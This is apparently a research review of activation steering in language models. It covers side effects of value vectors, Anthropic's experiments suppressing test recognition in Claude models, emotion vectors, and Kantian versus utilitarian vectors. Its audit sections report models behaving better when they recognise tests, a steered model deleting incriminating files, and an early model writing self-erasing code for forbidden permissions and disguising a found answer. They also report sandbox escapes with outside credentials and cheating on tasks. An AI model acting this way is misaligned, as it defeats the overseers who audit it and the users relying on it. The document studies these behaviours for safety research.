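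Li and Kasneci tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness on harmful requests, both alone and under six attacks. Three of the attacks were not used in training. The table gives the average attack success rate, as a percentage, at a coefficient of 1.

| Vector | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
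| Usual refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Trained direction removed | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

The corrected vectors kept most or all of the intended effect. Averaged over adding and subtracting the vector, they produced 105% of the original change in behaviour in Qwen 7B, 88% in Qwen 14B and 113% in Llama. They caused almost no extra refusals of ordinary instructions. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, refusals were up to about 4 points higher than with the original vector, but stayed within about 3 points of the unsteered model.

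Li and Kasneci's results are good evidence that a vector for one of these behaviours need not make the model less safe, but weaker evidence that the original vector contains a distinct harmful part. In both Qwen models, attacks succeeded less often with the corrected vector than without steering, so the method added safety as well as removing harm. The training encourages this by rewarding vectors that produce more refusal than the unsteered model does. The trained direction is defined by the effect of removing it, and they do not claim to know what it represents.

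How well the harmful component can be separated from the steering effect also depends on the limits set in training. When the researchers dropped the limits on both behaviour and false refusals for Llama's corrigibility vector, attacks almost never succeeded, but refusals of harmless requests rose by about 50 points and the model lost the intended behaviour. They describe the harmful component as separable but "tightly entangled" with the steering effect and with appropriate refusal. Removing more than one direction did not help. On Qwen 7B's power-seeking vector, removing two lowered the attack success rate slightly more than removing one, but halved the intended effect.

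An operator would have to repeat the training for each vector. The results also don't show how well a corrected vector would withstand an attack designed against it.

### Whether honesty and harmlessness have smaller side effects

These experiments don't show that vectors for honesty or harmlessness generally have smaller side effects than other vectors. None of them both steers honesty itself and measures a wide range of other behaviours. The closest evidence is that the honesty vector from Herbster and colleagues had the beneficial side effect of removing about half of a misaligned model's bad answers.

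In one encouraging result for harmlessness, steering harmful-intent detection in Gemma 3 4B affected only 9 other behaviours, compared with about 22 for the average vector and 36 for initiative. This result covers one behaviour in one model, and the count partly depends on how often the test prompts give a behaviour a chance to appear.

Removing refusal had the widest side effects in *SteeringSafety*, but it also had the strongest intended effect. For the two methods that remove a difference-of-means direction, the ratio of intended effect to entanglement on refusal ranged from 4.6 to 9.7, with one model's result missing for one of the methods. The best ratio any method reached on hallucination was 1.8. But Siu and colleagues warn against comparing effectiveness across perspectives, because the unsteered models start from different scores. The refusal ratios also come from making models less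 harmless, so they can't show that a vector for more harmlessness would have a high ratio too.

### What causes the cross-effects

When steering one behaviour changes another, the model may relate the two concepts. If it uses some of the same internal mechanisms to defer to a user and to comply with a harmful request, then any vector that increases deference may weaken refusal. Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as a cause but did not test this hypothesis.

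Side effects may also come from the vector itself. Siu and colleagues steered Llama against inventing facts in two ways, and one reduced contradictions of supplied texts while the other increased them. Because the model and the target were the same, the model's concept of hallucination alone can't explain the side effect. Li and Kasneci's corrected vectors also suggest that the vector matters, because they kept the intended behaviour but lost the effect on attacks. The contrast examples used to build a vector might introduce such an effect if they differ in confidence or compliance as well as in the intended trait.

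Some cross-effects may not require a shared representation. A vector that makes answers longer leaves more room for examples, caveats and suggestions, and a judge will score the answers higher on all three. Ong and colleagues found that response length explains at most 19% of the variation in the matrix, so length can't be the main cause, but other features of the text could have similar effects.

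Researchers could separate these explanations by building several vectors for the same value from different examples and with different methods, then measuring the side effects of each. Braun and colleagues have shown that vectors for one behaviour can point in very different directions and still steer about equally well. If an honesty vector weakened refusal however it was built, the model probably connects honesty with refusal. If only one version did, the examples or the method would be the likelier cause.

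## Steering in developers' audits of frontier models

Most of the experiments so far used open models, many with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Developers can run similar experiments on large commercial models that outsiders cannot steer. Anthropic does this when it assesses new Claude models, and publishes the results in system cards, which are long reports on each model's abilities and safety tests.

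Most of this steering pushes a model away from *evaluation awareness* rather than toward a value. Evaluation awareness means signs in a model's text or activations that it treats a conversation as a test. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will pass a safety audit but may behave badly with real users. If a model starts to misbehave when researchers suppress this recognition, the audit may have overstated the model's safety.

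### Suppressing test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives the clearest numbers. The main test used 100 *honeypots*, invented scenarios that give a model a motive and an opportunity to do something seriously wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of them, compared with about 11% for its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. But in more than 80% of the scenarios, the newer model said it was being tested, so part of the improvement might come from recognising the test.

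The researchers chose 14 directions that seemed related to this recognition. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Four of these had become more active on misbehaviour tests over the course of training. The other four were contrast vectors, each from a single pair of prompts. In one pair, one prompt described the assistant as undergoing testing in a simulated conversation, and the other described it as simply talking to a user. The researchers subtracted the directions at every token and set the strength by hand, as high as they could without garbling the text.

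| Test | Said it was a test, unsteered | Misbehaved, unsteered | Misbehaved, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Subtracting any of the 14 directions made the model say less often on the honeypots that it was being tested. Most of the directions either did not raise misbehaviour or raised it to between 1% and 5%, which is one to five answers on 100 prompts. Only the largest effects, 8 or 9 answers, are clearly more than noise.

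As a control, the researchers steered with ten random features and saw no misbehaviour. This is good evidence that the named features did more than disturb the model. The evidence is weaker for the contrast vectors, because the random features had the same length as the other features, while each contrast vector kept its own length.

In one scenario, the model has been passing a company's private techniques to students and learns from emails that a scan will soon find the evidence. A maintenance window gives it a chance to delete the files without leaving a record. The unsteered model refused and did not mention a test. After a contrast vector for testing was subtracted, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files without comment. Anthropic notes that models usually reason aloud before they misbehave in such scenarios. The steering may have pushed this one into taking every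 available action without considering the ethics, or it may have impaired the model's reasoning. If either is true, the deletion is poor evidence of what the model would do in a real company.

The researchers also steered the model in 50 longer audits, in which another AI model invents a situation and plays the user. Steering with two directions, "fake or suspicious content" and the contrast between fictional and real scenarios, increased several kinds of bad behaviour more than steering with random features did. In one audit, the steered model trained a system on user data marked "do not use" and wrote that this broke the rules. The extra misbehaviour was mostly compliance with harmful instructions, and the researchers saw no sign that the model had begun to pursue harmful goals of its own.

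An earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests less often and misbehaved slightly more. Steering affected it more strongly, and some directions made it misbehave more often than Claude Sonnet 4 on the honeypots. Anthropic reasonably concludes that test recognition explains some of the improvement during training and that the rest is independent of it. In 1,000 unsteered answers from the earlier version, the activity of the four features that had grown during training weakly predicted misbehaviour.

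### Later Claude models

Anthropic repeated the experiment on three later models, each time with different directions, strengths and tests.

| Model | Directions subtracted | Control | Effect on misbehaviour in audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Four contrast vectors and several features | Random features | Modest rise; a similar but weaker rise with the control |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Four contrast vectors | Vectors from unrelated sentences | Moderate rise for one vector; much smaller changes for the others and the control |
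| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Three contrast vectors | Vectors from unrelated sentences | Moderate rise for all three |

Anthropic removed honeypot-like scenarios from Claude Opus 4.5's training data because it suspected that they had made models more likely to recognise tests. The model mentioned tests less often at first, but by the end of training it did so about as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Steering had little effect on its behaviour. On tests of deception and sycophancy, some directions made the model behave worse, others made it behave better, and random features sometimes changed the scores by as much. When the steered model failed the deception test, it typically hid from users that it had been instructed to mislead them, but it did not give them harmful advice.

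Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) used control vectors made from pairs of sentences such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". Such controls match a contrast vector better than random features do. Only one of the four vectors for test recognition, the contrast between testing and conversation, clearly raised misbehaviour. With that vector, the steered model misbehaved more than the unsteered Opus 4.5 but less than the unsteered Sonnet 4.5. The other three vectors had equally plausible names but much smaller effects.

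The rise came mainly from cooperation with users who wanted to do harm and with harmful system prompts. Scores for blackmail, sabotage, sycophancy and deceiving users on a developer's instructions stayed near zero in separate tests. The researchers also subtracted refusal vectors while the model answered biology questions, to check whether it was hiding knowledge it might consider dangerous, and its accuracy did not change.

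In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview reported a similar pattern, again with the largest rise in cooperation with misuse. No steered transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Even when steered, the model misbehaved less than unsteered Opus 4.6.

The table can't show whether test recognition matters less in newer models, because too much changed between the experiments. Its results also come from the company's own tests, which outsiders can't repeat.

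The question matters more as models mention tests more often. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test with more than 1,800 tasks, most of which a model could solve only by escaping a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. But it also expressed suspicion of being tested more often than earlier Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict. The drop could be a real improvement, a response to the test, or both. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", citing the company's August *Risk Report* (2026). That report lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests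 more often than the company believes.

### What a rise in misbehaviour means

The worrying interpretation is that the steered model behaves as the unsteered model does when it doesn't recognise a test. If so, Claude Opus 4.6 would help people misuse it more often in deployment than in audits.

Anthropic offers another interpretation, that asking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. People who want harmful help often invent a respectable reason for it, so a model that has lost its suspicion of invented stories will be easier to fool. It would still have that suspicion in deployment, where nobody subtracts the vector. Similarly, if a bank told its clerks to treat every identity document as genuine, they would approve more fraudulent loans, but this wouldn't show that they had been careful only because they feared an inspection.

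The results fit the second interpretation somewhat better. If a model were hiding harmful aims from its testers, suppressing test recognition should reveal more deception and attempts to gain power. In both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, those scores moved little, while cooperation with misuse rose. The steering may also have made the models more compliant for reasons unrelated to tests. Anthropic thinks its vectors for Sonnet 4.5 are unlikely to contain something about ethics as well as test recognition, because neither the prompts nor the feature labels mention good or bad behaviour, but labels are weak evidence of what a vector does.

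The null results are less reassuring than they look because steering did not remove the model's recognition that it was being tested. Anthropic checked this in Opus 4.6 with an *activation oracle*, a model that describes another model's activations in words. On the blackmail test, steering almost stopped Opus 4.6 from mentioning a test, but the oracle still found signs that it recognized one in a large share of the answers. A model may keep behaving well because it still treats the scenario as a test.

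The oracle's figures are probably too high, because the researchers counted an answer as showing recognition if the oracle reported it on any one of 50 sampled tokens. If the oracle wrongly reported recognition on 2% of tokens, and these errors were independent, it would flag about 64% of answers from a model that had recognised nothing.

Researchers could separate the two interpretations by steering the model on requests that, without steering, it shows no sign of recognizing as tests. In audits of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs of test recognition in 7.6% of turns, compared with about 0.3% of 2,700 turns from its staff's use of Claude Code, its programming tool. If subtracting the vector made the model more cooperative with real misuse attempts that it had not taken for tests, the subtraction would be doing something other than suppressing test recognition.

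### Known answers and open models

Nobody knows how a released model would have behaved in an audit if it had not recognised the test, so auditors cannot check whether steering brought out that behaviour. Researchers could check this in a model organism, a model they have trained to do one thing in tests and another in deployment. If steering during a test brought out the deployment behaviour and a random vector did not, that would be strong evidence for the method, although a model trained to have two modes may represent the difference more clearly than an ordinary model does.

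Several later studies use the prompts from Hua and colleagues' *Steering evaluation-aware language models to act like they are deployed* (2025). In each of the 16 pairs, one prompt tells the model that it is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. Anthropic used these prompts for two of its four contrast vectors in Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. In Opus 4.6, neither vector had more than a small effect on misbehaviour.

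*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* rebuilt the vector from the same pairs in six open models. At the best layer, it separated ordinary chats from benchmark questions with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. But a prompt's score on the vector hardly predicted whether the model would say it was being tested, with a rank correlation below 0.19, about what a random direction gave in most of the models. Anthropic had a similar problem with Mythos Preview, where a probe for test recognition agreed only weakly with a second method that translates activations into text.

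Steering the activations of four open models toward "evaluator" made them talk more about being tested, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. An audit needs steering toward "real user", but that did not consistently lower the score, which was already close to zero. Steering toward "evaluator" could have raised the score just by making words about evaluation more likely.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applied the method to a test of whether models favour their own survival. In Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, suppressing test recognition barely changed the rate of self-preservation, while steering toward recognition lowered it from 56.7% to 39.9%. The paper treats the first result as a sign that the model was not hiding its bias from testers. But the unsteered model used words related to testing in only 0.8% of answers, so there may have been almost no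 recognition to suppress. The second result fits the idea that models behave better when they recognise a test, at least on this measure.

A model may behave better under test without doing so strategically. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that steering OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b with sycophancy features raised its recognition of tests about as much as steering it with scheming features. A model may notice tests because it is sensitive to what people expect of it, and then give them what they seem to want. Such a model could still behave differently in deployment, where expectations differ, but it would not be hiding a plan. Anthropic likewise suggests that recognising a test might only remind Sonnet 4.5 of its ethical principles.

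### Emotion vectors and destructive actions

Anthropic also steered Mythos Preview to find out why early versions sometimes took destructive actions while programming, such as deleting files without being asked or overwriting another developer's work. According to the model's system card, Anthropic took real sessions from its staff's use of Claude Code, cut each one off just before the destructive action, and had the model continue from there many times, with and without steering. This is much closer to real use than a questionnaire or an invented dilemma.

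Many of the vectors represented emotions and came from a method that Sofroniew and colleagues had developed on Claude Sonnet 4.5, using stories about 171 human emotions. Others were persona vectors for traits such as caution.

| Vector added | Reasoning before acting | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" | Less | More |
| Negative emotions, such as "frustration" and "paranoia" | More | Fewer |
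| Careful personas, such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" | More | Fewer |

Steering a programming assistant toward calm would have made it less safe, though an operator might well have tried it to make the assistant safer. Anthropic thinks that positive emotions push the model to act at once, while negative ones make it stop and think about the risks. The unsteered sessions support this. Readings on the positive vectors were higher before destructive actions than before harmless pauses for thought in similar sessions, and readings on the negative and careful vectors were lower.

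In one session, the model had searched a computer's memory for login credentials that it lacked. Subtracting and adding a feature for "unsafe and risky code" both reduced the searching. With the feature subtracted, the model carried on with the task by ordinary means, and with it added, the model called the task unsafe and refused. In other sessions, adding a moderate amount of the feature increased misbehaviour, and adding a larger amount led to refusals. Anthropic suggests that a small increase brings the forbidden idea to the model's attention, while a large one also activates the disapproval attached to it. A test at a single strength could therefore make the feature appear either to cause misbehaviour or to prevent it.

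### Emotions or situations

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, questions whether the emotion vectors represent anything like emotions. They may instead represent the model's situation, such as how few options remain, whether anyone is monitoring it and whether an action can be undone. People describe situations in emotional language, so a vector made from stories about desperation will also pick up the situation of an agent running out of options. Steering with that vector would then change behaviour only because it overlaps with the representation of the situation, which drives the behaviour.

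Peiris points out that "paranoia" is an emotion and "perfectionist" a personality trait, yet both vectors made Mythos Preview more careful. This is easy to explain if both put the model in a situation that calls for care. The system card also describes the model attempting a proof that could not succeed. Its reading on the "desperate" vector rose while it was stuck and fell when it settled on a trivial shortcut. Its readings on "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as it presented the finished but incorrect proof. Peiris thinks the readings follow the model's position in the task rather than any real success.

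In the earlier work by Sofroniew and colleagues, adding the "desperation" vector made Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheat more on its tasks, but its text showed no sign of desperation. Subtracting the "calm" vector also made it cheat more, and this time its text was visibly agitated. Peiris also argues that if desperation had caused the cheating, the text should have sounded desperate.

These arguments are suggestive but not strong. People can act out of desperation while sounding composed, and they can feel satisfied with a wrong answer. Peiris objects that if each kind of misbehaviour can have its own emotion, hardly any result could refute the emotional account. The situational account has the same problem, since almost any change in the readings can be described after the fact as a move from one situation to another.

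If emotions drive the behaviour, a developer could monitor a model for desperation and steer it toward more balanced states. If situations drive it instead, emotion vectors will miss any danger that has no emotional counterpart. Peiris's main concern is two episodes in which early versions of Mythos Preview hid what they had done. In one, the model wrote self-erasing code that gave it forbidden permissions. In the other, it accidentally found the answer to its task and widened its margin of error so that the result would not look suspicious. Anthropic reports sparse autoencoder features for concealment and manipulation in these episodes, but no emotion readings.

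Peiris proposes measuring the emotion vectors on those same episodes. If the readings stayed flat while the concealment features were active, that would show that emotion vectors miss an important kind of misbehaviour, but not that situations explain the destructive actions as well. To test that, researchers would need to vary situation and emotion separately, for example by changing the emotional tone of a programming task while keeping the task the same. Peiris notes that Anthropic has already used both tools together on the model's answers about its own circumstances, so it could make these measurements with its existing methods.

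## Tests of what a value vector carries

Peiris's doubt about emotion vectors also applies to value vectors. A vector called "honesty" can raise an honesty score by acting on something that only overlaps with honesty. Most experimenters compare the steered model with the unsteered model and with models steered by random vectors, and neither comparison can detect this.

### Why a gain does not identify its cause

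Suppose an honesty vector raises a model's honesty score from 40 to 70, while a random vector of the same length raises it to 42. General disturbance then explains about 2 of the 30 points. The other 28 could come from honesty or from anything else that distinguished the honest examples used to build the vector, such as a readiness to admit fault. Subtracting the random vector's effect can't separate the two, because a random vector doesn't consistently contain either.

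In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) found that vectors with similar gains on their target can have different side effects. They used Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which arranges values in a circle, with compatible values, such as benevolence and concern for all people, close together and conflicting ones, such as independence and conformity, far apart. They made a vector for each of 20 values with seven methods. Four start from differences between activations, as the difference of means does, and the other three search for a change that makes the wanted answers more likely.

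With 20 values on a circle, neighbours are 18 degrees apart, so the theory predicts a cosine similarity of about 0.95 for neighbours and −1 for opposites. In a pretrained version of Qwen 3.5 9B, the similarities between vectors from methods based on activation differences had rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.51 with these predictions. For the other three methods, the correlations were 0.03 to 0.12, too small to distinguish from zero. On two-option questions, both groups of methods made the model choose the target value more often, by comparable amounts. But the vectors based on activation differences also tended to raise compatible values and lower opposing ones, while the others affected related values less predictably.

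A test of benevolence alone would give similar scores to two vectors that affect a model's other values differently. Rewording all the questions and answers did not change the pattern, so wording is unlikely to explain it. Agreement with a psychological theory is still indirect evidence that a vector represents a value.

### When behaviour cannot single out a vector

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue more generally that steering vectors are not *identifiable*, meaning that a model's outputs don't uniquely determine them, because many vectors produce the same outputs.

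They consider a researcher who can read and edit the activations at one layer, as is usual in steering experiments. They assume that the later layers respond smoothly enough for a straight-line approximation, that the prompts are varied enough to bring out different amounts of the trait, and that steering has some effect on the output. They don't assume that the model represents the trait linearly, or that the trait is independent of the prompt.

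For a small push, the model's output scores are then approximately

o(x, v, α) ≈ o(x) + αJ(x)v

where o(x) is the unsteered output for prompt x, and J(x), the Jacobian, is a matrix that records how much each output score changes when each entry of the activation changes slightly. If a direction v₀ has no effect on any output score, then J(x)v₀ = 0, and adding v₀ to the steering vector changes nothing. The set of all such directions is the null space.

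Suppose a toy model has two numbers per activation, and its later layers depend only on the activation's component along (0.6, 0.8). The honesty vector (3, 4) raises that component by 5. The direction (0.8, −0.6) is at a right angle to (0.6, 0.8), so moving along it doesn't change the output. Adding five times this direction to the honesty vector gives (7, 1), which also raises the component by 5. The two vectors are 45 degrees apart, but no test of the output can distinguish them. The same is true for any other multiple of this direction, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect.

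Venkatesh and Kurapath's proof doesn't fully support their conclusion. Its assumptions guarantee that the later layers respond to some directions in the activations, but not that they ignore any. They expect the set of ignored directions, the null space, to be large because a model's outputs vary in far fewer ways than an activation has entries, but they don't measure it. The Jacobian also changes from prompt to prompt, so a direction with no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another. It approximates the effects of small pushes only, while many steering experiments use large ones. Venkatesh and Kurapath also argue that one could change the coordinates of the activations and adjust the next layer to match, but this gives a different vector for a rewritten model, not two equivalent vectors in the same model.

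Their experiment is weaker still. They made difference-of-means vectors for traits including formality, politeness and humour in Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, with 50 contrast pairs per trait. They then mixed each vector with a random one at a right angle to it, keeping the length about the same. Texts steered with the original and mixed vectors differed in score by only 0.08 standard deviations on average in Qwen and 0.10 in Llama. But the random vectors alone produced 96% to 101% of the original vectors' measured effect. If the later layers ignored the random component, as the null-space account holds, it should have had no effect by itself. More likely, the original vectors barely moved the scores, which relied on lists of marker words and simple features of style.

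Better evidence comes from Braun and colleagues, whose vectors for a single behaviour pointed in very different directions but steered about equally well. Nobody showed that these vectors match on every prompt, as strict equivalence would require, but a researcher could not have chosen between them by their average effect.

Venkatesh and Kurapath list four conditions, any of which could make the vector identifiable again.

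- **Independence.** If traits vary independently of one another and add together in the activation, a standard statistical method can separate them.
- **Sparsity.** If the true vector has only a few entries that are not zero, the researcher can look for the vector with the fewest.
- **Varied settings.** If the accidental features of the examples change from one setting to the next while the trait stays, the researcher can keep the part that all the settings share.
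- **Agreement across layers.** If a known rule links a trait's vector at one layer to its vector at the next, it rules out candidates that break the rule.

They do not show how often real models meet these conditions, and leave testing that to later work. Independence looks doubtful for values, because honest text is probably also more careful and less flattering than average. The most practical option is to derive vectors from varied settings. For example, if confessions give a vector containing honesty and apology, and factual statements give one containing honesty and confidence, comparing the two could isolate honesty.

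It matters more that a vector does what its name implies than that it is unique. If the vectors (3, 4) and (7, 1) had the same effect on every prompt, an operator could use either. The risk is that a vector gives the expected result on the tested prompts by changing something other than the named value, which researchers can check for by experiment.

### Two ethical theories as controls for each other

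Xu and Sun (2026) designed the *competing-target test* in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*. They made one vector for Kantian deontology and another for act utilitarianism, and used each as the control for the other. A Kantian and a utilitarian may both refuse to deceive a friend, but for different reasons, and they disagree when a lie would save a life. A vector that makes a model specifically more Kantian should therefore increase Kantian reasoning more than the utilitarian vector does.

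Xu and Sun used three chat models, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3.5 9B. For each of 64 dilemmas, they compared the activation after a neutral instruction ("Give a decision and a concise explanation of the reasons for it") with the activation after an instruction to apply one defined framework. They recorded both activations at the last token of the prompt, at layer 20 of 32. They turned the differences into vectors by taking the mean, running PCA and training a probe, and all three methods gave nearly the same direction.

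A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 on each of the two frameworks, based on which standard the answer applied, how it applied that standard to the case, and whether the standard supported the conclusion. An answer got no credit for naming a framework. This avoids the circularity in the work of Yuan and colleagues, who scored the probability of the framework's name.

The main result is the *specificity* of a pair of vectors, v_K for Kant and v_U for utilitarianism:

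½ [ K(v_K) − K(v_U) + U(v_U) − U(v_K) ]

K(v) and U(v) are the Kantian and utilitarian scores under vector v. Suppose both scores are 0.50 without steering. The Kantian vector raises the Kantian score to 0.70 and the utilitarian score to 0.65, and the utilitarian vector raises both to 0.68. The specificity is only ½ (0.02 + 0.03) = 0.025, even though each vector raises its own target score by about 0.2 and would look successful compared with a random vector that had no effect. Averaging over the two frameworks also cancels most of the distortion that would arise if one vector were stronger than the other.

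Xu and Sun decided beforehand that a specificity below 1/12 (about 0.083) was too small to be useful. They reported a null result only if the upper end of a confidence interval fell below this margin, so that they would not mistake a noisy experiment for evidence of no difference.

The table gives the vectors' specificity and the effect of naming the framework or tone in the prompt. Both are on a scale where 1 means complete separation and 0 means none. "Natural size" is the average length of the change that the instruction caused at layer 20. The small pushes were a sixth to a half of the natural size.

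| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen 3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework named in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Framework vectors, small push | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Framework vectors, natural size | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Framework vectors, twice natural size | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Tone named in the prompt | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Tone vectors, natural size | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
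| Tone vectors, twice natural size | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

Prompts separated Kantian from utilitarian reasoning almost completely. In one case, a teacher suspects a student of cheating and can either follow the school's policy or falsify evidence. OLMo's unsteered answer appealed to fairness and to the harm of punishing an innocent student, and scored 0.83 on both frameworks. When the prompt asked for Kantian reasoning, the Kantian score rose to 1 and the utilitarian score fell to 0. Adding either framework's vector left both scores at 0.83.

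The small-push results cover 32 new dilemmas in all, and specificity was below the margin in every model. At the larger of the two small pushes, 5% of vector pairs in Llama, 8% in OLMo and 33% in Qwen produced word-for-word identical answers. Any scoring rule gives identical answers the same score, so comparing them requires no judge. In Qwen, however, most of these answers also matched the unsteered one, so neither vector had any effect on them.

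That points to a weakness in the main experiment, because the vectors hardly changed the scores at those strengths, and two vectors with no effect will always look interchangeable. Three settings had seemed to raise their own framework's score by 0.09 to 0.10 on the four dilemmas used for tuning, but they lowered it slightly on new dilemmas.

The tests at natural size and above therefore matter more, although they covered only eight dilemmas. At natural size, specificity was still close to zero, but in OLMo and Qwen the confidence intervals were too wide to confirm that it was below the margin. At twice that size, specificity for OLMo's pair reached 0.14, but only because both vectors lowered the utilitarian score, the Kantian one more. The utilitarian vector therefore had the opposite of its intended effect, despite the higher specificity. One of the two vectors had also damaged coherence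 or accuracy beyond the limits Xu and Sun had set.

A pair of vectors can pass this test, as the tone vectors did. Xu and Sun built them in the same way, from instructions to answer in an optimistic or a pessimistic tone. At twice their natural size, the vectors reached the margin in all three models according to both the main judge, a Qwen model, and a second judge, Claude Opus 4.6.

The two judges also put the framework vectors they both scored in the main experiment into the same categories, but agreed poorly on how Kantian each answer was, with correlations of 0.22 to 0.34. No human checked the scores. This weakens the evidence for small differences between vectors, but it can't easily explain the gap between 0.03 and 0.74.

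### The shared part and the part that differs

Any two vectors can be split into what they share and what separates them. Xu and Sun write

v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d

where s = (v_K + v_U)/2 is the shared component and d = (v_K − v_U)/2 is the specific one. If both vectors have length 1 and their cosine similarity is c, the squared length of s is (1 + c)/2 and the squared length of d is (1 − c)/2.

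When the unit vectors for two frameworks have a cosine similarity c of 0.875, the part they share has 93.75% of each vector's squared length. The specific part, d, has the other 6.25%, which gives it a length of 0.25. The vectors are about (0.97, 0.25) and (0.97, −0.25), with the shared direction first. Steering with either one at length 4 moves the activation by about 3.9 along the shared direction and by 1 along the direction that separates the frameworks, with opposite signs for the two vectors. Moving it by 4 along the separating direction would take a push of length 16, which would also move it by about 15.5 along the shared direction.

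The Kantian and utilitarian vectors had a similarity of 0.90 in Llama and Qwen and 0.85 in OLMo, so the part that differs between them had 5% to 8% of the squared length. The tone vectors had similarities between 0.2 and 0.5, so the part that differs had 25% to 40%. Two vectors for the same ethical framework, made from different collections of dilemmas, had an average similarity of 0.65 to 0.82, which is lower than the similarity between the Kantian and utilitarian vectors. The choice of dilemmas therefore changed a vector more than the choice of ethical theory did.

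Xu and Sun recorded activations under other instructions to find out what the shared part represents. The shared part pointed in nearly the same direction as the effect of asking the model to apply some unnamed ethical framework, and was less similar to the effect of adding an irrelevant paragraph of the same length. Vectors for virtue ethics and two versions of social contract theory also contained it. Instructions to take an economic or a legal perspective had a shared component too, and its similarity to the ethical one was about 0.7. Much of a "Kantian" vector therefore seems to represent a request to reason from some stated perspective.

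Applied alone, the shared part moved answers toward Kantian reasoning a seventh to a third as much as a prompt did. Random vectors of the same length also moved answers that way, about a tenth as much as a prompt, because disturbing the model lowered the utilitarian score more than the Kantian one. The shared part had a clearly larger effect than the random vectors only in OLMo.

### Stronger pushes and other layers

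One remedy is to drop the shared part and steer only along d. At its natural size, this vector recovered about a tenth of the prompt's effect, no more than a random vector as long as the original framework vectors. Larger sizes recovered a quarter to four tenths before coherence and accuracy fell too far, while a random vector of similar length recovered at most an eighth. At eight times the natural size, steering recovered just under half of the effect in Llama and Qwen but reduced quality unacceptably, and every answer from OLMo ran on to the token limit.

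The tone vectors also recovered 25 to 40 percent of the effect of their prompt. This match suggests that a single added vector can recover at most about that much in these models for either kind of target, and that the original framework vectors recovered far less because most of their length was in the shared part.

Xu and Sun also tested whether averaging a vector over many dilemmas loses information specific to each one. For every test dilemma, they computed the difference between the model's activations under the two framework instructions and added that instead. These dilemma-specific vectors did no better than the averaged one.

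Changing the layer hardly helped either. Across three layers in each model and a few more in Llama, only one setting out of 24 reached the margin, and the layers around it did not. Adding vectors at three layers at once had a similar effect to steering more strongly at one layer.

In the most informative experiment, Xu and Sun replaced activations instead of adding to them. They gave the model the neutral prompt, but overwrote the last prompt token's activation at every layer with the one it would have had under a framework instruction. This reproduced the instructed model's prediction for the next token exactly. But the answer that followed showed at most a tenth of the separation between frameworks that the instruction itself produced, and the Kantian and utilitarian replacements often led to the same answer. The model seems to keep using the instruction's tokens as it writes, and the last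 token's activation doesn't summarise the information it gets from them.

### Three explanations

One explanation is that the contrast data were poor. An instruction to apply Kantian ethics differs from a neutral instruction in two ways, because it asks for an ethical framework and specifies which one, so the vector mixes the two. This explains well why the original vectors were interchangeable, but it doesn't explain why steering along d, which contains only the difference between the frameworks, had modest results.

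The data might still be poor because Xu and Sun recorded activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any moral reasoning. Herbster and colleagues built their honesty vector by averaging activations over whole answers. A fair test would take Kantian and utilitarian answers that reach the same verdict on the same dilemma, build vectors from the text of the reasoning, and run the competing-target test on those vectors. If they passed, the original data would be at fault.

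Another explanation is that the models have a general concept of ethical reasoning and no separate direction for each framework, which would account for the large shared component. Xu and Sun also describe earlier work on eleven models and six moral systems, in which directions for different systems could substitute for one another.

The strong form of this explanation is probably wrong, because pushing along d separated the frameworks somewhat, and more than random vectors did. There is also other evidence of some separate structure. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, trained probes for five kinds of moral judgement in six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. A probe for deontology partly worked on questions about virtue, while one for commonsense morality failed badly on questions about justice. This would be surprising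 if all five relied on a single sense of what is acceptable. But the probes also relied partly on the question templates.

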